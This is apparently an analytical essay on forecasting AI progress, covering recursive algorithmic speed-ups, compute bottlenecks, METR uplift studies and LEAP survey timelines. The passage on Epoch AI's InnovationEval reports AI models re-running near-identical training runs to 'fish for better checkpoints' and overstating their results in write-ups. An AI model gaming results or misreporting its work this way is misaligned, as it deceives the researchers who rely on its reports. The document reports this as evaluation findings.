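dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × L^λ, where L = C × A

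A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of AI labour, and C is the compute that runs the AI researchers. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research work. (This assumes that better algorithms make AI cheaper to run as well as to train.) Substituting C × A for L and dividing by A gives

percentage growth of A ∝ C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If C stays fixed and efficiency doubles, the extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up without more compute if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller.

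The table shows one case on each side of this threshold. In both, AI does all the research, compute stays fixed, and efficiency starts out tripling each year.

| | First tenfold gain in efficiency | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 | 19 months | 11 months | 6 months |
| λ = 0.5, β = 0.75 | 34 months | 60 months | 108 months |

If λ and β were equal, every tenfold gain would take 25 months. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of λ ÷ β was about 1, which is the threshold, so a small error in that estimate would be enough to change which row applies.

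Taken literally, the first row implies infinite efficiency after 44 months. Nobody expects that, and Ord shows that this result depends partly on the choice of formula. For example, if the percentage growth rate rises only with the logarithm of A, progress keeps speeding up but efficiency never becomes infinite.

Ord thinks modellers have also neglected the generation time, which is how long each round of the loop takes. A lab has to turn better algorithms into a working model before that model can help with research. If every round takes the same time, capability can't become infinite by any date, however large the improvement per round. In the first row, the fourth tenfold gain would take just over three months and the fifth less than two, which may be too short to train and test a new model. Very fast growth would therefore probably end once developers could no longer shorten the rounds.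 According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord doesn't expect an explosion but still considers the possible speed-ups one of the biggest issues in AI.

### Experiments still need chips

The main brake on the loop is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use compute that AI labour can't create. Suppose that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that research effort is

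√(L × E)

where E is experimental compute. If E stays fixed, doubling L raises effort by only about 41%. Progress then speeds up only if λ is more than twice β. The first row of the table no longer passes: its tenfold gains would take 29, 39 and 52 months. With λ ÷ β at about 1, the loop would fall well short of sustaining itself unless compute grew too.

Even this formula gives labour a fairly large effect, because enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. A hundred times as much labour, with the same experimental compute, gives ten times the effort. A stricter formula uses the harmonic mean, 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/E), with L and E both starting at 1. A hundred times as much labour then gives 1.98 times the effort, and no amount of labour could more than double it.

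Nobody knows which formula is closer to the truth. Abundant AI labour could save compute by checking code before a run, stopping hopeless runs early or choosing experiments more carefully. These savings would probably get harder to find over time. Some ideas work only at large scale, and reasoning can't fully replace testing them at that scale.

### Small errors that grow quickly

Suppose a forecaster assumes that efficiency will keep tripling every year, but the first row of the table is right. The forecast is then too low by a factor of 1.2 after one year, 2.7 after two, and 39 after three. The first year's error is smaller than the uncertainty in most estimates of algorithmic progress, so the forecaster would have little reason to revise the forecast. If the second row is right, the same forecast is too high by a factor of 2.4 after three years.

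A temporary speed-up could also mislead forecasters, who would predict far too much progress if they extended the fast period. If AI made every researcher ten times as productive and then improved no further as a research tool, algorithms would end up about 3.2 times as efficient as otherwise, assuming λ ÷ β is 1 and labour and compute have equal weights. That is roughly one extra year of progress. Growth would jump and then return to its old rate, because researchers would use up the easier ideas sooner. Progress would stay fast only if AI's contribution kept growing.

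### How much faster are researchers working?

The newest controlled evidence is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up the same fine-tuning script, which further trains an already trained model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is a large gain between two models, but it comes from a single task with an easily measured goal. The pilot also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show how much either model sped up the work overall.

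METR's assessment of Anthropic covers much more of the research process. METR estimated that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that METR had access to training metrics, results for internal models and interviews with staff. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible ones. METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

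Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers themselves would have to be for overall AI progress to double in speed. If training compute and algorithms used to contribute equally to progress, and compute growth hasn't changed, algorithmic progress must triple for the total to double. If labour and experimental compute also matter equally, tripling algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour, because the square root of nine is three. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because ideas have become harder to find after months of fast progress. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

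For AI to make a researcher ten times as fast, it would have to help with at least nine-tenths of the work, measured by the time it used to take. If it helped with exactly nine-tenths, that work would have to become instant. A discussion of a post by Kwa, of METR, applies similar arithmetic to the rise in Anthropic's code output. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding, and each project still needs the same mix of code and other work. Instant coding would let them finish at most twice as many projects, and so write at most twice as much useful code. A much larger rise would mean that AI had also sped up the other work, or that much of the code was of little use. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the post's conclusions.

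People judge their own speed-up from AI poorly, so the agreement between Cotra's estimate and the staff's offers only limited reassurance. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) considered the company's staff survey weak evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR trials of software developers found much smaller effects than surveys do. An April 2026 survey at Anthropic gave a fourfold speed-up in coding, while one METR trial found that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. The trial result is probably an underestimate, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The oldest trial found that early-2025 tools made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer (*METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, 2026).

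These results cover different people, tasks and models, so they don't show a clear trend. But the tools have clearly improved since early 2025, and the trials that found little benefit are now poor guides to the size of the effect.

### Can AI do the research without people?

AI can speed up research long before it can fully automate it. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) defines full automation as the point where a leading lab could fire its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and judged it a substantial step forward on tasks that are easy to check, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

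Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests AI models on a whole research project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each tried to invent a method for the later stages of training that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with those of a method people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper that introduced this method.

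GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Fable 5's method did not improve performance. On a more generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, but its method slowed training considerably and seems to copy earlier techniques. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from chance variation between them. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The models overstated the results in their write-ups, so a human would have had to check everything.

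Coming up with good ideas was only part of the difficulty. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably learned about the human method in training but also failed to match it. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several poor experiments. Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch AI gave it the paper. However, the test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye think models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

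Kirgis and colleagues used a different test in July 2026 because most evaluations cover only narrow tasks whose results are easy to check, as *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer each question, and the papers' authors graded the work. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. Authors may favour their own approach to a question, and two papers are a very small sample, but the pattern matches what happened in InnovationEval.

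Epoch AI's staff found AI closer to being useful for their own work, which includes planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65% of the standards for these tasks. In a colleague's earlier trial, AI had failed every task.

AI can double the pace of progress at Anthropic and still fail at whole projects in these tests, because people at Anthropic can choose the ideas and reject bad results while AI does the engineering. The tests gave the models no such help. Anthropic also has stronger unreleased models and far more compute. These differences explain a moderate speed-up quite well but a tenfold one less well, because models that waste days on poor experiments leave people with a lot of slow work.

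### What forecasters expected

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration was. Effective compute would have to grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. METR reports a median probability of 20% from the experts and 8% from the superforecasters.

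The forecasters then considered how their estimates would change if AI outperformed people at open-ended, month-long research projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. Both groups thought better results on day-long tasks would give them little new information, since many already expected AI to master those tasks by 2027. Anthropic's apparent doubling makes the low figures look less reliable, but it concerns one company, uses a different measure and has lasted only about a year. The medians are also fragile, since there were only 18 participants.

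The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the same mechanism in the fourth wave of its LEAP survey, in November and December 2025. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

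That miss is smaller than it sounds. A commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven points. At the time of the survey, the four leading models had solved one problem each and three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, but those models had already solved three of them.

The AI Futures Project includes the feedback loop in its forecasts. Its model projects how AI speeds up coding and the choice of experiments, feeds the extra research into algorithmic progress, and repeats. In its first update of 2026, the project moved Eli Lifland's median for an automated coder from early 2032 to mid-2030 and made a similar change to Daniel Kokotajlo's. The forecasters had shortened their estimates of the time-horizon doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months.

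By summer the group preferred to extrapolate the coding speed-up itself, because nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need. The simplest version assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2, the speed-up needed at 20, and the doubling time of the speed-up minus one at 5 months. Growing from 1 to 19 then takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028. The group also began to allow for the time needed to train new models, which made very fast acceleration less likely in its simulations.

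METR's findings about Anthropic changed these forecasts abruptly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt's forecast was also too low, at a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

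All of the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group reached the new date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
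|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending recent gains in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

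The agreement is weaker evidence than five independent forecasts would be, since nearly all the methods rely on Anthropic's data or METR's reading of it. The earliest date has a further problem, because it comes from keeping only the runs that match an outcome the model considered very unlikely. These are the model's most extreme runs, and they may be fast for the wrong reasons. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later. They could not establish why the model had been wrong.

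### Counting on a speed-up that doesn't last

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people have revised their forecasts too quickly. Tadepalli at first largely agreed with METR's report. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli thinks growth in experimental compute is a likely driver.

In Cotra's simple model, if labour and experimental compute have equal weight, a lab with four times the experimental compute its old trend implied would make algorithmic progress twice as fast, without any help from AI. That speed-up would fade once spending on chips reached its limits. A speed-up caused by AI labour could last longer, although the shortage of chips for experiments would still limit it. Outsiders can't tell the two causes apart while the most relevant evidence remains secret.

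The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli's second objection is that METR studied only AI research, and other fields may need data that labs can't collect quickly, however fast their automated researchers work. This seems right, so a forecaster can accept all of METR's estimate and still expect slow progress in law or management.

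Growth in a total can also speed up without feedback. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold throughout. Combined growth sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

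Outsiders may also find it hard to detect faster progress from measures of capability. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with the Mythos generation and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Including the internal models makes the faster rate much clearer, but outsiders have few results for those models.

Informed people still disagree widely. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

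For forecasts of the next year or two, the assumed growth rate matters more than whether an intelligence explosion is possible. The Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising 14 points a year. If AI speeds up research enough to double that pace, a forecaster who extends the old trend will be 14 points too low after a year. A forecaster who assumes the doubling will be 14 points too high if the pace falls back to 14, and the error will be larger if they also assumed that growth would keep accelerating.

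## Do current forecasts already assume a slowdown?

Many forecasters already expect AI progress to slow, at least beyond the next year. The clearest evidence comes from the eighth wave of the LEAP survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included questions about METR's time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median answers for experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel had 339 experts when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the survey.

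### Two growth rates in one survey

Participants forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of 2026, and the year in which that horizon would reach 8 hours. When the survey began, the longest was 1.5 hours.

A forecast that the horizon will grow from H₀ to H₁ in m months implies a doubling time of

m ÷ log₂(H₁ ÷ H₀)

The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That is 1.18 doublings in 8.4 months, or about one every 7 months. The median expert also gave a 50% chance of reaching 8 hours by 2030, which takes 2.4 doublings from the starting level. If "by 2030" means some time between the middle and the end of that year, doublings take an average of 21 to 23 months.

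| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year of reaching 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Implied doubling time, rest of 2026 | 7 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| Implied doubling time, April 2026 to 8 hours | 21–23 months | 11–13 months | 56–58 months |
| Implied doubling time, end of 2026 to 8 hours | 34–39 months | 15–20 months | 89–93 months |

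The last row starts from each group's own forecast for the end of 2026. By that measure, experts expected doublings to take about five times as long after 2026 as during 2026.

Even the forecasts for 2026 assumed slower growth than METR had recently measured. Starting from 1.5 hours, METR's trend since 2019 would reach 3.7 hours by the end of 2026, close to what experts and superforecasters expected. The trend since 2023 would reach 5.8 hours, and the trend since 2024 about 11. METR fitted these trends to 50% horizons but describes the trends at 80% as very similar.

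### Did the panel really expect growth to slow?

Comparing two medians can be misleading, because the middle answer to each question may come from a different expert. But disagreement about the growth rate can't by itself explain the gap between them. If each expert assumed a constant doubling time, even a different one, the expert with the middle doubling time would give the middle answer to both questions, and both answers would imply the same rate. Many experts must therefore have expected growth to slow, or approached the two questions differently.

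Both explanations are plausible. Limits on money and chips are a good reason to expect slower growth before 2030. But forecasters may also simply extend the latest figure when asked about the end of the year, and judge by how hard the tasks seem when asked about 8-hour tasks. In the 2022 tournament, participants' direct forecasts of transformative AI were much lower than their own forecasts of its drivers implied.

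Some experts may also have been thinking of ordinary software work, although the question was about METR's benchmark. Naam found that horizons inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for real work. Closing that gap would take about five doublings, or nearly three years at seven months each. A date around 2030 is therefore much less pessimistic if it refers to ordinary software work.

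Errors in METR's measurements are too small to justify such a late date. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. If horizons double every seven months, this changes the date of reaching a given horizon by only about two to four months.

However, METR's data can't show whether a slowdown is coming. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to the revised tasks. The curves matched past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

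### The forecasts fell behind within weeks

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Under the median expert's forecast, horizons would not have reached that level until early December. The result also already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

METR's best published figure was 1.5 hours, but better models could already exist, because METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, sometimes publishes much later and does not test every release. AI had not made seven months of progress in three weeks. Anyone who treated 1.5 hours as the current level started too low, which made their forecast too low even if they assumed the right growth rate.

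In June METR (2026) tested the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. The tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its ability, but METR considered the results consistent with progress roughly on trend.

According to the report that Faisal relays, by November the latest models could do tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, the 80% horizon is now between 7 and 10 hours. The experts' forecast for the end of 2026 would then be too low by a factor of two to three, and AI would have reached or nearly reached 8 hours about four years before the experts' median date.

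This conversion is rough, and METR's November tasks differ from those behind the April figure. But the 2030 date looks far too late even without the conversion. If the horizon measured in May 2026 doubled every seven months, it would reach 8 hours around February 2027. To take until mid-2030, it would have to double only once every three years. The superforecasters' 2028 date would require a doubling time of at least a year, even if they meant the start of 2028.

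### Other forecasters assume faster progress

LEAP also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median expert gives even odds that it happens by 2050, which implies only about a 40% chance overall by that year.

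AI Digest's respondents expected much faster progress, with a median date of 2030 for human-level AI. The definitions differ, but AI Digest's covers at least as wide a range of tasks, so the difference doesn't explain a gap of 20 years.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes AI Digest's repeat of its survey for 2026. Respondents predicted benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue, how much AI speeds up work, and public opinion. The survey closed on 25 January, four days before METR published Time Horizon 1.1, so respondents could consult only METR's older estimate of the trend since 2023, which showed slower growth.

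AI Futures Project notes that the respondents' 2025 benchmark forecasts were about right. This accuracy is weak evidence for their longer-term views, including their 2030 date, because people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well in 2025. Some of the organisation's own staff placed near the top, and their worst results came from expecting too much progress. Jonas Vollmer, who came 10th of 413, was too high on SWE-bench Verified, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen were too high on RE-Bench.

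Forecasters also change their assumptions, sometimes quickly. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared prominent forecasters' dates for AGI over time. During 2025, many moved their dates later, including Kokotajlo, Dario Amodei and the Metaculus community. Only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

METR's assessment of Anthropic prompted further revisions in November. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concluded that AI was already much better at AI research, and improving faster, than he had realised. This corrects both the starting level and the growth rate, which his 2023 model had set too low. He changed his view less on whether progress will keep accelerating once AI does all the research, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow it.

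LEAP's participants seem to revise their views more slowly. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, they rated AI's likely social impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Social impact depends on much more than capability, so the ratings are only indirect evidence about their forecasts of AI progress.

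In the next LEAP wave, in May and June, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2028, and 50% by 2030 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). METR's time-horizon chart covers public models, so such restrictions could slow the trend on the chart while AI inside the labs kept improving at the old pace. A forecast that correctly predicted the chart could then be too low for the best existing system.

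### The same slowdown, opposite errors

The table shows the factor by which each forecast misses over 24 months, using the earlier error formula and assuming that every forecaster knows the true level at the start. A four-month doubling time is close to METR's trend since 2023, and seven months is close to the trend since 2019. Twelve months represents the LEAP superforecasters' average doubling time on the way to 8 hours, and 21 months represents the experts' average.

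| Actual doubling time | Forecaster assumes 4 months | Assumes 7 months | Assumes 12 months | Assumes 21 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Correct | 5.9 too low | 16 too low | 29 too low |
| 4 months for a year, then 12 months | 4 too high | 1.5 too low | 4 too low | 7.2 too low |
| 7 months | 5.9 too high | Correct | 2.7 too low | 4.9 too low |
| 12 months | 16 too high | 2.7 too high | Correct | 1.8 too low |
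| 21 months | 29 too high | 4.9 too high | 1.8 too high | Correct |

Suppose horizons are doubling every four months and the doubling time lengthens to 12 months, a severe slowdown that cuts the growth rate by two-thirds. Forecasts that extend either of METR's trends would then be too high, but those that assume a 21-month doubling time would still be too low, because they assume an even greater slowdown. If the slowdown starts a year from now, forecasts that extend METR's seven-month trend would also be too low over the next two years.

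An outdated starting level changes these results. Someone who started from 1.5 hours in April 2026, when a model could already manage 3.1 hours, started too low by a factor of 2.1. If that person assumed a seven-month doubling time and the true figure was 12 months, the two errors would partly cancel. After two years the forecast would be too high by a factor of 1.3, instead of the 2.7 that the doubling-time error alone would produce.

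For the experts' average rate to be right, the doubling time would have to lengthen from 3.6 months to 21, an 83% fall in the growth rate. In the model where growth in time horizons slows in proportion to growth in compute, compute would then grow only 1.3-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest training runs in recent years. Better chips alone would probably make compute grow faster than that, even if spending stopped rising. A compute slowdown would therefore not be enough to make the experts right. Other sources of recent progress, such as the rapid growth of RL, would also have to fade, or longer tasks would have to become harder for AI.

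A milder slowdown, in which compute growth falls from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, is easier to imagine. In the same model, even a seven-month forecast would then be slightly too low.

The measured bias of AI forecasts will therefore depend partly on whose forecasts people count. Suppose the true doubling time is 12 months, and half the forecasts in a sample assume 7 months while the other half assume 21. Their average error on a logarithmic scale would be close to zero, so the bias would seem to have disappeared even though every forecast was wrong by a factor of about two or three.
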